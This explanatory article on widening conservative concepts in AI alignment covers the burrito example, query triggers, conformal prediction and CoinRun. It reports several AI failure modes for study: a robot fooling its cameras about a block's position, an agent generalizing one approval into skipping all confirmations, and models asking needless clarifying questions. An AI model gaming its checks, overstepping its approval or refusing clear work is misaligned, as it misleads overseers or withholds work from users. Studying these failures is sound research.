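# Widening an AI's Conservative Concepts by Asking People About Boundary Cases

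## What a conservative concept is and why it has to grow

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their operators intend, a *conservative concept* is a fairly simple rule that fits the examples people have labeled and accepts as few other cases as possible. An AI that acts only on cases inside such a concept stays close to what people have already approved, but it never does anything very new. One proposed remedy is for the AI to ask a person to label cases that the examples leave open, then widen the concept to include those the person approves.

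The alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the underlying problem in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried much of the early writing on alignment. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 Machine Intelligence Research Institute research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed the same problem among eight open problems.

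### Classifiers and their mistakes

A classifier is a program that sorts cases by whether they belong to a category. It learns to do this from examples that a person has labeled yes or no. It learns a concept, which in machine learning means a test that any new case either passes or fails.

The test can go wrong in two ways. A *false rejection* excludes a case that people would have wanted included. A *false acceptance* includes a case that the people who set the task would reject if they had full information. For a program that sorts holiday photos, the two mistakes are about equally annoying. For an AI that makes things or carries out plans, a false rejection usually means a missed opportunity, while a false acceptance results in a real object or event.

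Making things also changes which cases the classifier has to judge. A photo sorter gets whatever photos arrive, but an AI whose goal is to produce something the classifier accepts will search through everything it could produce and pick whatever scores best, which may look nothing like the examples. Taylor and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of a good outcome. The simplest concept that separates smiling faces from other things also covers microscopic smiley shapes, and a given amount of matter yields far more of those than of people.

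Yudkowsky introduces the remedy with a numerical example. Someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Many rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | New numbers it allows |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | −1, 21, 9^999 and so on |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
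| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | none |

The first rule is simple but very broad. The last is as narrow as possible, but it is just a list. The two in the middle are both simple and conservative in Yudkowsky's sense. *Open-Category Classification*, a forum post on the same problem, describes the aim geometrically as finding the smallest and simplest volume that encloses the training examples. How simple a rule is depends on the vocabulary available. A commenter under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* doubted that the rule about primes is simpler than the list, since a learner with no concept of primes would have to include their definition in the rule.

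It is tempting to think that an ordinary classifier would do all this if its designers simply made false acceptances expensive. A commenter under Yudkowsky's page wrote that version down as a loss, the penalty that training tries to make small:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false acceptance rate) + (1 − λ) × (false rejection rate) + λ × (complexity of the rule)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much simplicity counts, and the factor of 100 makes one false acceptance as bad as a hundred false rejections. All four rules in the table classify the seven labeled numbers correctly, so both error terms are zero and the factor of 100 has no effect. The formula then picks the simplest rule, "all odd numbers". The factor would matter if the error rates included unlabeled cases, but then somebody would have to know their labels. Yudkowsky resists the summary "a classifier that avoids false positives"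 for the same reason. The training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so Arbital's page has the AI stay very close to the positive examples instead of guessing what people meant. A conservative learner therefore needs a penalty for every case it accepts, labeled or not.

### Burritos and screwdrivers

Yudkowsky's main example is the burrito problem. A user asks an advanced AI for a burrito, and the AI should make a real burrito that is safe to eat. People show it five burritos and five other things. None of the ten contains poison, so the simplest rule that separates the burritos from the other things doesn't need to mention poison, and the AI could satisfy it with a burrito full of botulinum toxin.

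Each negative example rules out one danger, and people have to think of every danger themselves. If they add a burrito with botulinum as a negative example, the AI may learn to avoid botulinum but still use ricin. If they also add one with ricin, it may still use radioactive iodine-131.

A conservative concept relies on the good examples to rule out bad cases. Five decent burritos share many properties that nobody thought to mention. They are made of ordinary ingredients, somebody cooked them, and nothing in the filling would surprise a cook. A rule that accepts as little as possible, without simply listing the examples, will require many of these properties. The hope is that a burrito containing ricin will lack at least one of them, so the rule will exclude it even though no one thought of ricin. This depends on the AI being able to represent the property that the poisoned burrito lacks.

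Yudkowsky wants a concept's boundary drawn around the things that caused the AI's sensory data, not around the data, because two burritos can look the same in a photograph even if only one would kill the person who eats it. A comment on Arbital's list of subproblems relays a real example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to bring about whatever it recognised as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The commenter thought the group fixed this by adding the robot's joint positions to its inputs, which works for one block and one slot.

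Taylor and colleagues use screwdrivers to show how a concept can be too broad or too narrow. People give a system detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and ask it to make a screwdriver. If the system uses the simplest concept, it may make an extremely tiny one, because tiny screwdrivers are cheaper and easier to produce. The smallest possible concept includes only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it reports that it can't make a screwdriver. Asking for something statistically indistinguishable from the examples doesn't help much either, since the system may be far better at telling objects apart than at making them. For example, it might lack the exact shade of paint on the handles.

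A concept that would yield a fairly average new screwdriver lies somewhere between these ends. Taylor and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether such concepts form a natural kind. This fairly serious gap is one of the better arguments for a concept that starts narrow and grows. If the examples don't determine the right width, somebody will have to correct the boundary later, and the errors of a narrow start are easier to correct. An AI that wrongly refuses to make a chicken burrito because all five examples contained beef can still ask about chicken, but if its concept is too wide and it has already served a burrito containing ricin, asking won't undo the harm.

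Keeping a concept narrow permanently also has drawbacks. A commenter on Arbital's list remarked that conservative generalisation puts an AI at a significant disadvantage to one that is not conservative, and people who can choose between the two may not choose the cautious one. The unfamiliar option is also sometimes safer. Yudkowsky extends conservatism from objects to plans. A conservative planner makes a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, as people usually do, rather than by building nanomachinery to assemble one. But he also imagines a situation in which every ordinary plan has more side effects than the nanomachinery. An AI with a fixed conservative concept would then have to choose a worse plan or give up.

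### Where the asking comes in

For that situation, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI keep the unusual plan, flag the step that makes it unusual, and show that step to the user before acting. He distinguishes this from finding a plan with few or no unusual steps. He also sees flagging as one way to make conservatism itself safer, which matters to him because a sufficiently strong search might find a dangerous instance even inside a simple, narrow concept.

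He adds that flagging has the standard problems with user checking. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* names two, deciding what to ask about first and not manipulating the user. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* adds that the person checking may stop being alert to errors, or may be tempted to skip the check because the AI guesses right 99% of the time, even though the stakes call for far better.

Taylor and colleagues propose that a conservative concept could be the set of cases considered unambiguously positive. An ordinary classifier sorts cases into two groups, but this definition leaves a third, the *boundary cases*, which the labeled examples neither clearly include nor clearly exclude. They treat detecting these cases as a separate research problem and say that a system that finds one should consult a person.

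Recent work on AI agents (language models that act through software tools) has arrived at the same three-way split for practical reasons. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a small guard model that sorts an agent's proposed actions into execute, ask and refuse, and argues that many actions are neither strictly safe nor inherently unsafe. A guard with only those two labels, it argues, has no label for actions that should be checked first.

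Together, the proposals form a loop. A *query* is a request for a person, the *labeler*, to judge a case before the AI acts on it.

1. While working on a task, the AI comes up with a case: an object it could make, or a step it could take.
2. It tests the case against the current concept. If the case is clearly inside, the AI goes ahead. If it is clearly outside, the AI drops it. The test by which the AI decides that it must ask is the *query trigger*, and there are several competing ways to build one.
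3. If the trigger fires, the AI describes the case to the labeler and waits.
4. On a yes, it acts. On a no, it refrains and looks for something else. If no answer comes it also refrains, and this default is what makes the scheme cautious.
5. It updates the concept. A yes adds a positive example, and the set of accepted cases grows to include the new case and perhaps others like it, which is called *widening*. A no adds a negative example that keeps the boundary where it was or pulls it in.

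Suppose the five original burritos all came in wheat tortillas and the shop has only corn. The AI proposes corn, finds that no example covers it, and asks the user whether corn is acceptable. The user says yes. The AI doesn't need to ask about the next corn burrito, and the update rule determines whether it needs to ask about a spelt tortilla.

*DoubleAgents* (2025) implements this in a system that handles correspondence with people such as invited speakers. A component called the Edge Case Detector checks whether the system's current policies cover an incoming message. When a speaker asks to present over Zoom and no policy mentions remote talks, the system describes the request to the user and asks what to do. It records the reply and uses it to refine the policies, so it can handle more situations on its own.

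The last step is easier to get wrong than it looks. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example in which a user approves deleting one set of benchmark results and adds, "no need to check with me." The agent then saves a note that this user does not want confirmation before actions in general. This is also widening, because the user's approval covered only those results.

### Asking for permission and asking for information

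Active learning is an existing field of machine learning in which programs choose questions to ask people. An active learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and asks for the labels that will eliminate the most of them. Labels cost money, so researchers usually judge a learner by how few it needs to reach a given accuracy. The learner can ask about any example in a pool of unlabeled ones or make up its own. If the labeling stops early, it answers with its best guess.

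The conservative AI asks when its task leads it to an action it has no approval for, because it may not act without an answer. If no labeler is available, it doesn't take the action. Reducing the number of labels needed is still useful, but a scheme that halves the questions has failed if it lets through one poisoned burrito. Taylor and colleagues make this point about methods that promise a correct answer about 95% of the time, noting that for their purposes even a single error could be highly undesirable.

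Questions that refine a concept efficiently can still fail to check whether it is the concept the user meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with an old machine-learning fable about a neural network that supposedly learned to spot camouflaged tanks. All the photos with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the photos without them on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Suppose a program then tries to refine this concept of brightness by showing the user random patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The user, who has no idea what is going on, says that none of them are tanks, and the program concludes that a tank requires a *very* sunny picture. Each answer was correct and the program used it efficiently, but it never asked whether the user meant tanks or sunshine.

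So a conservative AI should look for cases, such as a tank on a cloudy day, where two quite different ideas fit the examples equally well. A good active learner could pick the same picture if it had both ideas among its hypotheses, and Taylor and colleagues describe one that asks about a tank in the wrong weather for this reason. Work on conservative concepts and work on active learning use many of the same methods, and they differ mainly in what happens before the answer arrives.

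*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should check with their users, makes a related distinction between asking for approval ("May I permanently delete this file?") and asking for a missing fact ("Which of the two files do you mean?"), because the two kinds of mistake need different fixes. A query in the loop above partly does both. It asks permission for the case at hand, and the answer also gives the AI evidence about what people mean by the category, which it will use when nobody is there to ask.

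### Does conservatism need to be a separate idea?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought it might not. In a comment on Arbital on 16 March, Christiano (2016) wrote that the natural approach is to take a probability distribution over what it means to be a burrito, and then make the thing most likely to be a burrito instead of the most burrito-like thing.

The number example shows why this is attractive. Suppose the AI gives 50% to "all odd numbers", 20% each to "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19", and 10% to the bare list (the weights are invented). The chance that a number belongs is the total weight of the rules that accept it, which is 50% for 9^999, 70% for 9, 90% for 7, and 100% for 5. An AI that picks the number most likely to belong will pick 5, or 7 if it needs a number that isn't on the list, without being told to be conservative. The cases close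 to 100% are also roughly the ones that Taylor and colleagues would call unambiguously positive.

Yudkowsky replied that it was not obvious to him that the two approaches are equivalent. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. An AI that maximises the probability of "burrito" might remove every trace of staleness, or go even further along whatever dimension separates fresh from stale, and produce something unlike any burrito anyone has eaten. This problem doesn't appear in the toy calculation because each rule gives only a yes or no, so the safest number has to lie where all the rules overlap. When confidence keeps rising along some dimension, its peak can lie well outside the examples. A hypothesis that burritos can also be too fresh would move the peak back towards the examples, if the AI had that hypothesis and gave it enough weight. Yudkowsky's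 more alarming case is an AI that models how people recognise burritos and builds a weird object whose appearance makes them suddenly certain it is one.

He conceded that, with enough imagination about hypotheses, trying to fit all of them well might amount to conservatism, and that simply maximising the mixture might turn out conservative in practice. But he argued that building the caution in directly could be easier to engineer for systems not far above human ability. He seems right that maximising is the weak point. An AI could instead stop at "likely enough" and prefer, among the cases that qualify, those nearest the examples, but that preference is itself conservatism.

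Three days later, Christiano (2016) turned to how "burrito" is defined. He felt hopeless about relying on an AI to generalise from samples as people intended, with or without conservatism. But he argued that if "burrito" means whatever a process that people can actually run would identify as a burrito, given enough time, then a learner rewarded by that process has a strong incentive to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" itself, and designers can leave the caution to the learner. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed that the process acting as judge knew about every poison and could not be taken over by the AI. Christiano answered that the judge might only have to be modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If it checks 1% of cases, it can use fifty times the maker's resources on each check and still use half as much as the maker overall. He also wanted the judge to assess the steps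 of a plan before the AI takes them, much as Yudkowsky's flags do. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win reliably.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the AI should actually ask a person. In the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano objected that a system which needs a person in every medium-term or long-term decision will quickly become impractical. He described a variant that consults a human with small probability and otherwise predicts what the human would have said. Yudkowsky worried that the AI might correctly predict that a person would approve a proposal that kills them, because the search that produced the proposal had selected a case where people mistakenly approve something extreme. Asking the person would not remove that worry, because if the prediction is correct, the person would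 make the same mistake when asked.

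## How the system notices that a case falls outside the concept

A person can only judge the cases that the AI brings to them, so the scheme depends on the query trigger. If the trigger doesn't fire for a burrito containing ricin, the AI serves it, no matter how carefully a person would have labeled it. If the trigger fires for every burrito, the AI saves the user little or no work.

Most triggers are one of three kinds. Some compare several rules that all fit the labeled cases, and fire when the rules classify a new case differently. Others measure how far a new case is from the labeled ones. The third kind uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a confidence threshold from the system's record on past cases.

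### Disagreement among rules that fit the labels

A disagreement trigger uses the labeled cases and a set of hypotheses about the concept. The system discards every hypothesis that gets a label wrong and applies the rest to the new case. If they all classify the case the same way, the system treats it as clearly inside or outside the concept, accordingly. If they disagree, the system asks a person.

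In Yudkowsky's number example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to the concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not. Suppose the system starts with three hypotheses about the concept, and its designers later add a fourth, that only 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it.

| Hypothesis | 7 | 8 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Odd from 3 to 19 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Prime from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no | no |
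| **Result with these three** | accept | reject | ask | ask |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no | no |
| **Result with all four** | ask | reject | ask | ask |

With three hypotheses, the system accepts 7 on its own. It asks about 9 because the hypotheses differ on whether the number must be prime, and about 21 because they differ on whether the category stops at 19.

The bare list fits all seven labels, so the system can't discard it. But the list rejects every number it doesn't contain, so the system now has to ask about 7 and every other new number that any hypothesis would accept. All the hypotheses still reject new even numbers. The labels haven't changed, and the system is more cautious only because someone added the list to its hypotheses. A system whose only hypothesis is "odd" would never ask anything and would accept 9^999. So whoever chooses the hypotheses also chooses how cautious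 the system is, before any labeler has answered a question.

Weighting the hypotheses reduces this but doesn't remove it, because the designer still has to choose the weights and the threshold. If the bare list has a weight of 10%, as in the earlier calculation, a system that acts on 85% support accepts 7, while one that requires 95% asks about it.

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that uses a unanimity rule to translate questions into a formal language. It answers "don't know" unless every translation scheme that fits its training examples gives the same result. For example, it can work out the translation of "area of Ohio" from three training examples by taking the translation of "cities in Ohio", subtracting that of "cities in Iowa" and adding that of "area of Iowa". Every scheme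 that fits these examples must give this answer, even if the schemes differ on what individual words mean.

Such a system makes no mistakes if the true scheme is among the candidates and the labels are correct. Under those conditions it never discards the true scheme, so any unanimous answer is also the true scheme's answer. It also answers as often as it safely can, because when the surviving schemes give different translations, any of them could be right. An adversary who picks the questions can make the system answer "don't know" more often but can't make it wrong. This matters for a conservative AI because its own search can be as good as an adversary at finding odd cases.

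Khani and colleagues relaxed the requirements on a valid translation scheme to make the computation faster, which let in more candidates and left fewer questions on which all of them agreed. They tested the system on a standard set of US geography questions, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. It made no errors and produced a full translation for 59% of the test questions, while the best conventional system of the time had 91.1% precision and recall. The proof doesn't strictly cover this test, because real questions violate some of the paper's assumptions, so the lack of errors is encouraging evidence but not a guarantee. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning uses much the same rule and also limits how often the system may ask.

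A large neural network is harder to fit into this family because it is a single hypothesis and, as Taylor and colleagues note, such networks are notoriously overconfident. Designers therefore have to get the rival hypotheses from somewhere else.

### Distance from the labeled cases

A distance trigger compares a new case with the labeled cases and doesn't need rival hypotheses. Each case is described as a list of features. The trigger scores how far the new case is from the labeled ones or, in the low-density version, how sparse the labeled cases are around it. The AI asks about the new case when the score passes a threshold.

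Deep-SVDD, a typical anomaly detector, trains a neural network to turn each familiar case into a point and to pack all the points into the smallest possible sphere. A new case's anomaly score is the distance of its point from the centre. Designers can set the threshold using the training scores, for instance so that the AI asks about any case that scores higher than 95% of the training cases. This is close to the geometric picture of a conservative concept as the smallest simple volume around the examples.

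Distance triggers are good at catching *novel cases*, the boundary cases that are uncertain because they are unlike anything labeled so far. In an example from Arbital, a planner in a game is supposed to move a box to the end of a room. Its training examples show human players running around, but the planner can also fly. If it flies the box across, the box ends up in the usual place, but no labeled example contains a flight, so a distance trigger that compares movements will fire.

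Novelty measures also miss some boundary cases. The number 9 lies between 5 and 13, so it doesn't look novel, although some hypotheses in the table include it and others exclude it. The results also depend on how the designers measure distance. On the number line, 6 is one step from 5 and 7 is two steps away, so 6 looks more familiar than 7 even though every hypothesis in the table excludes 6. A lethal dose of ricin changes the weight and ingredients of a burrito less than replacing the beef with chicken does. A designer could choose a measure in which ricin makes a large difference, but that would require thinking of ricin in advance, which conservative concepts were supposed to make unnecessary.

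Adding detail doesn't solve this, because the more features a description has, the more likely every case is to be far from every other. A distance trigger that used the detailed screwdriver scans would fire for every new screwdriver, and the user would have to answer questions about details such as paint.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a system that already gives each possible answer a confidence score, but it doesn't require those scores to be reliable. It outputs a set of answers that remain plausible. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

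In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built a robot planner called KnowNo this way. A user might tell the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter.

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collected 400 example scenarios and labeled the correct option in each. For every scenario they calculated an error, which is 1 minus the score the model gave the correct option.
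3. They choose a target, such as being right 85% of the time, sort the 400 errors and take the 341st smallest, because 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

Suppose *q* is 0.7, so an option needs a score of at least 0.3 to stay in. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in and the robot asks. If they score 0.8 and 0.1, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

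The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The set includes the correct option if this error is no larger than *q*, and the chance of that is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold a little further, so that the target holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 scenarios they collected.

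In tests, the robots came close to their target success rates. A robot arm that sorted toy food had a target of 75% and completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked a question at 58% of steps and at least one question in 92% of trials. In a kitchen task, the researchers replaced the original model with GPT-3.5, whose scores were biased towards options D and E. The planner still reached its target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67% with the original model. The method's main attraction is that poor confidence scores make the planner ask more often but leave the guarantee intact.

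But the guarantee is an average over scenarios. If one scenario in twenty is of an unusual kind, the robot can get all of those wrong and still meet an 85% target. In some of its errors, the set will contain a single, wrong option, and the robot will act on it without asking anyone, which is the kind of false acceptance a conservative AI should avoid.

The larger problem is that the method assumes a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, and a novel case by definition doesn't. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an army that disguises its tanks after learning that the other side has a tank classifier. Ren and colleagues deal with a milder version, in which a robot's early steps change what it sees later, by calibrating on whole sequences of steps. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which also uses language models to plan for robots, still relies on calibration missions drawn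 independently from one fixed distribution. Widening the concept makes the assumption harder to maintain, because each time people approve a boundary case, the AI moves into cases that the calibration set didn't include. People would have to label a new set from time to time, and it's not obvious how to draw a fair sample of things the AI hasn't considered yet.

### When all the hypotheses are wrong together

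Suppose the person who labeled the numbers was picking those written without the digits 4, 7 or 8. This rule fits all seven labels. But the three original hypotheses all accept 7, so the system wrongly accepts it without asking. Adding more hypotheses about parity, primality and size wouldn't reliably help, because the rule depends on how a number is written and nothing in the system represents that.

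The bare list would have prevented this mistake, because it forces a query about every new number the system might accept. But this works only if the system can tell a new case from an old one. Suppose two burritos have the same description inside the system and only one contains ricin. The poisoned burrito then counts as already on the list. Its distance from the approved burrito is zero, and any confidence score calculated from the description is the same for both. All three kinds of trigger therefore fail, and no choice of threshold fixes this.

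Taylor and colleagues say the tank classifier would automatically become uncertain about a tank in the wrong weather if it kept a probability for how much the light level matters. They add that this depends on having the right variables, which is quite difficult in practice. They would also like a learner that detects when none of its hypotheses describes the world well and flags its predictions. This would at least cover cases where the missing feature leaves some visible trace.

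On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI treat a case as exceptional if it is the only one inside the concept that also has the special property the AI was searching for. If only one approved burrito had some unheard-of effect, the AI would ask the user about it, even if it passed every other test. But he points out that anything an AI plans is special because the AI planned it. This test might therefore flag everything, and he doesn't say how to prevent that.

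### The misplaced coin

CoinRun, a simple platform game, is an easy way to study the missing-feature problem. An agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and holes, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training equally well, and agents tend to learn the second. When researchers move the coin, the agent runs skilfully past it to the right-hand wall. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

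In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such an agent could avoid failure by asking for help. They trained a second agent on levels with the coin in random places and used it as the helper. At each step, a trigger determined whether the first agent made its own move or used the helper's. They compared seven triggers on 1,000 levels each.

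Five of them used the agent's probabilities for its next move, on the theory that an agent in an unfamiliar situation will be unsure what to do. For instance, they fired when the top choice had a low probability or when the probabilities were widely spread. The other two used Deep-SVDD to detect unusual situations. One applied it to the image on the screen, and the other to the agent's internal representation of that image, taken from a late layer of its neural network.

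All seven triggers did better than never asking, even when the agent asked rarely. But the five based on move probabilities mostly fired at the far right wall, where the training levels had always ended, after the agent had already missed the coin. They rarely fired when the agent met the coin in the middle of a level, though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. Deep-SVDD did somewhat better, especially with the internal representation. That version asked throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

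Trinh and colleagues then tried having the agent ask for help at random. This clearly beat the five triggers based on move probabilities and did about as well as Deep-SVDD. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from letting a better player make some of the moves, and very little from choosing when to ask. They suspect that random asking helps because it brings in the better player early, before the agent makes a mistake.

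To test whether better timing was possible, they trained two more controllers directly on levels with misplaced coins. A real designer couldn't do this without knowing in advance how the world will change. Both controllers did far better than any of the triggers. The one given the screen as input asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The agent's representation probably doesn't contain the coin. Going right had always earned the reward, so the agent never needed to track the coin during training.

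The experiment was limited to one game and one training method. The helper was another program that supplied one move at a time, and the agent learned nothing from the help. The result still casts serious doubt on triggers built on what the agent has learned to pay attention to, because such a trigger couldn't react to the coin even though it was in plain view on the screen.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) approached the same game through *concept extrapolation*, which means safely extending the concepts an agent learned in training to new situations. Its algorithm, ACE, recorded images from 50 levels with misplaced coins, without any information about rewards. By comparing these images with the training data, ACE produced two hypotheses about what earns the reward, reaching the right-hand side or getting the coin. It could then show a person two images, one scoring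 highly under each hypothesis, and ask which was correct. One answer was enough to choose the hypothesis the agent then trained on.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without an answer, pursuing both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE after one answer | 71.70% |

Having the second hypothesis accounted for about half of the improvement over the standard agent, and the rest came with the person's answer. This fits the number example, where the system can ask about 9 only if primes are among its hypotheses. ACE also learned directly from the images, so it didn't depend on a representation that had already left out the coin.

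ACE is proprietary and the scores come from its developers, so outsiders can't tell how it found the second hypothesis or how often it would do so elsewhere. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. ACE also needed to explore the new levels before it asked anything. Exploring is harmless in a video game, but an AI that isn't allowed to act on unfamiliar cases can't always explore them first. It could perhaps use recordings or simulations, if any are available.

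### Whether language-model agents ask when they are uncertain

Many language-model agents have no separate query trigger. The same model proposes an action and decides whether to check with the user first. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that this decision is only weakly related to the model's uncertainty.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model picks it from 24 similar ones. They measured the model's uncertainty by having it assign probabilities to the pieces in a separate step. When the instructions got vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77% and the stated uncertainty rose too, as it should. Adding lookalike pieces also made the request ambiguous and raised errors from 19% to 50%, but the stated uncertainty barely moved.

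The models also rarely asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of instruction turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%, with GPT-5.5 in the same range, and they went ahead without asking on most of the turns where they were least certain. Making them act on their stated uncertainty would help only a little, because it is higher for a wrong placement than for a right one between 55% and 66% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

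Part of the trouble may be that a single confidence number combines different kinds of uncertainty. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent choosing a shirt can have low confidence because many shirts are similar or because the user never gave a size. Only the user can supply the missing size. Matsnev therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step, its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. When the second number passes a threshold, the program sends the user a question, whatever action the agent chose.

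Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had details deliberately removed. Performance was measured by F1, which rises when an agent asks about the incomplete tasks and falls when it asks about the complete ones. On the household tasks, the two-number method's average F1 was 73% higher than that of a single confidence number and 36% higher than that of a method that also reminds the agent of its earlier confidence. The two-number method did best for all five models on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks. These are relative gains on tasks where something is plainly missing. A boundary case is often harder to spot, because the request can be complete while the proposed action is unlike anything the user has approved.

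Agents can also ask for clarification too often. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied small open models in a simple office setting. In one example, a user asks the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means even though there is only one. Four of the five models asked such unnecessary questions on more than 80% of clear requests. The researchers then looked inside the models for one sign of whether the model represents the request as ambiguous and another of whether it is about to ask.

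In those four models, the internal representation correctly marked the request as clear even when the model asked anyway. Changing that representation didn't affect what the model did. Adjusting a different internal direction, linked to the decision itself, turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions across the five models. So a better ambiguity detector wouldn't help these four models, because their decision to ask doesn't depend on the one they already have. The fifth model, Phi-4, asked needlessly only about a third of the time, and when it did, it seemed to represent the request as ambiguous. Zavattari and colleagues had screened thirteen model families to find five that asked needlessly only some of the time, and all five are small, so it's unclear how far these results apply to the strongest models.

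These results are a good argument for putting the query trigger outside the agent, as *SAFETY SENTRY* does with its execute-ask-refuse guard. Its tests measured how often a guard asked unnecessarily and how often it failed to ask when it should have. Many general-purpose models tested as guards made few errors of one kind but many of the other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should have let through, but it let through more than 57% of those it should have asked about. The purpose-built guard kept both rates low. It compares the probability of "execute" with the probability of "ask", and deployers can move the threshold between the two without retraining the guard or weakening its refusals.

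The guard learned when to ask from about 7,800 actions, labeled using fourteen patterns written by its developers. They report that it also worked on an email service they had kept out of its training, so it can handle unfamiliar software. It is harder for the guard to handle an action that is dangerous in a way none of the fourteen patterns describes, because it then has the same problem as the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin.

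## Which outside cases to put to a person

A query trigger can flag far more cases than anyone has time to judge. If twenty yes-or-no properties describe a burrito, there are 1,048,576 possible burritos. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, report that an expert could label 100 simple robot scenes in two minutes. At that speed, labeling every burrito would take about 350 hours, so the AI has to choose which cases to ask about.

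The AI could ask only about cases that its current plan would use. It could also ask where the hypotheses that fit the labels disagree most, or at the edge of the concept, where a yes would let it accept the most new cases. Yudkowsky's number example shows how these rules differ. Suppose the AI gives the four hypotheses the same invented weights as before, including 50% for "all odd numbers", and accepts a number only when every surviving hypothesis includes it.

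| Question | Chance of a yes | New numbers the AI accepts after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does 7 belong? | 90% | 7, 11, 17 |
| Does 9 belong? | 70% | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Does 21 belong? | 50% | all other odd numbers |

If the task needs just one new number, an AI that follows its plan can ask about 7 and will probably be finished after one question. An AI that looks for disagreement asks about 21, because the weights split evenly there. An AI that tries to widen its concept also asks about 21. That question teaches the AI the most, but it also does the most damage if the right hypothesis is missing. A yes to 21 leaves "all odd numbers" as the only hypothesis, so the AI then accepts 9^999 without asking, which is a false acceptance if the labeler was thinking of odd numbers below 100.

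### Asking where the hypotheses disagree

The mildest form of this rule, called CAL after its inventors, runs the disagreement trigger on a pool of unlabeled cases and asks about every case that sets it off. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) explains that CAL does not seek out especially informative cases. It would ask about whichever of 7, 9 or 21 came first.

Other methods rank the cases. Query by committee ranks them by the amount of disagreement, so it would favour 21. A third approach counts, for each case, the pairs of far-apart hypotheses that will lose at least one member whatever the labeler answers. This keeps the AI from asking about a case that is informative only if the answer is surprising.

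Choosing cases well can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a user likes burritos up to some unknown level on a spiciness scale from 1 to 1,000. The AI can ask about level 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on, finding the limit in about ten questions. If it chose levels at random, it would usually need hundreds.

This works because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. If the user instead likes exactly one level and the others could be anything from bland to painful, each "no" rules out only one level, and the AI might need 999 questions. Hanneke notes that for many learning problems, including some simple and natural ones, choosing the questions carefully gives no advantage in the worst case over getting labels for random examples.

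### SafeOpt and the edge of the safe set

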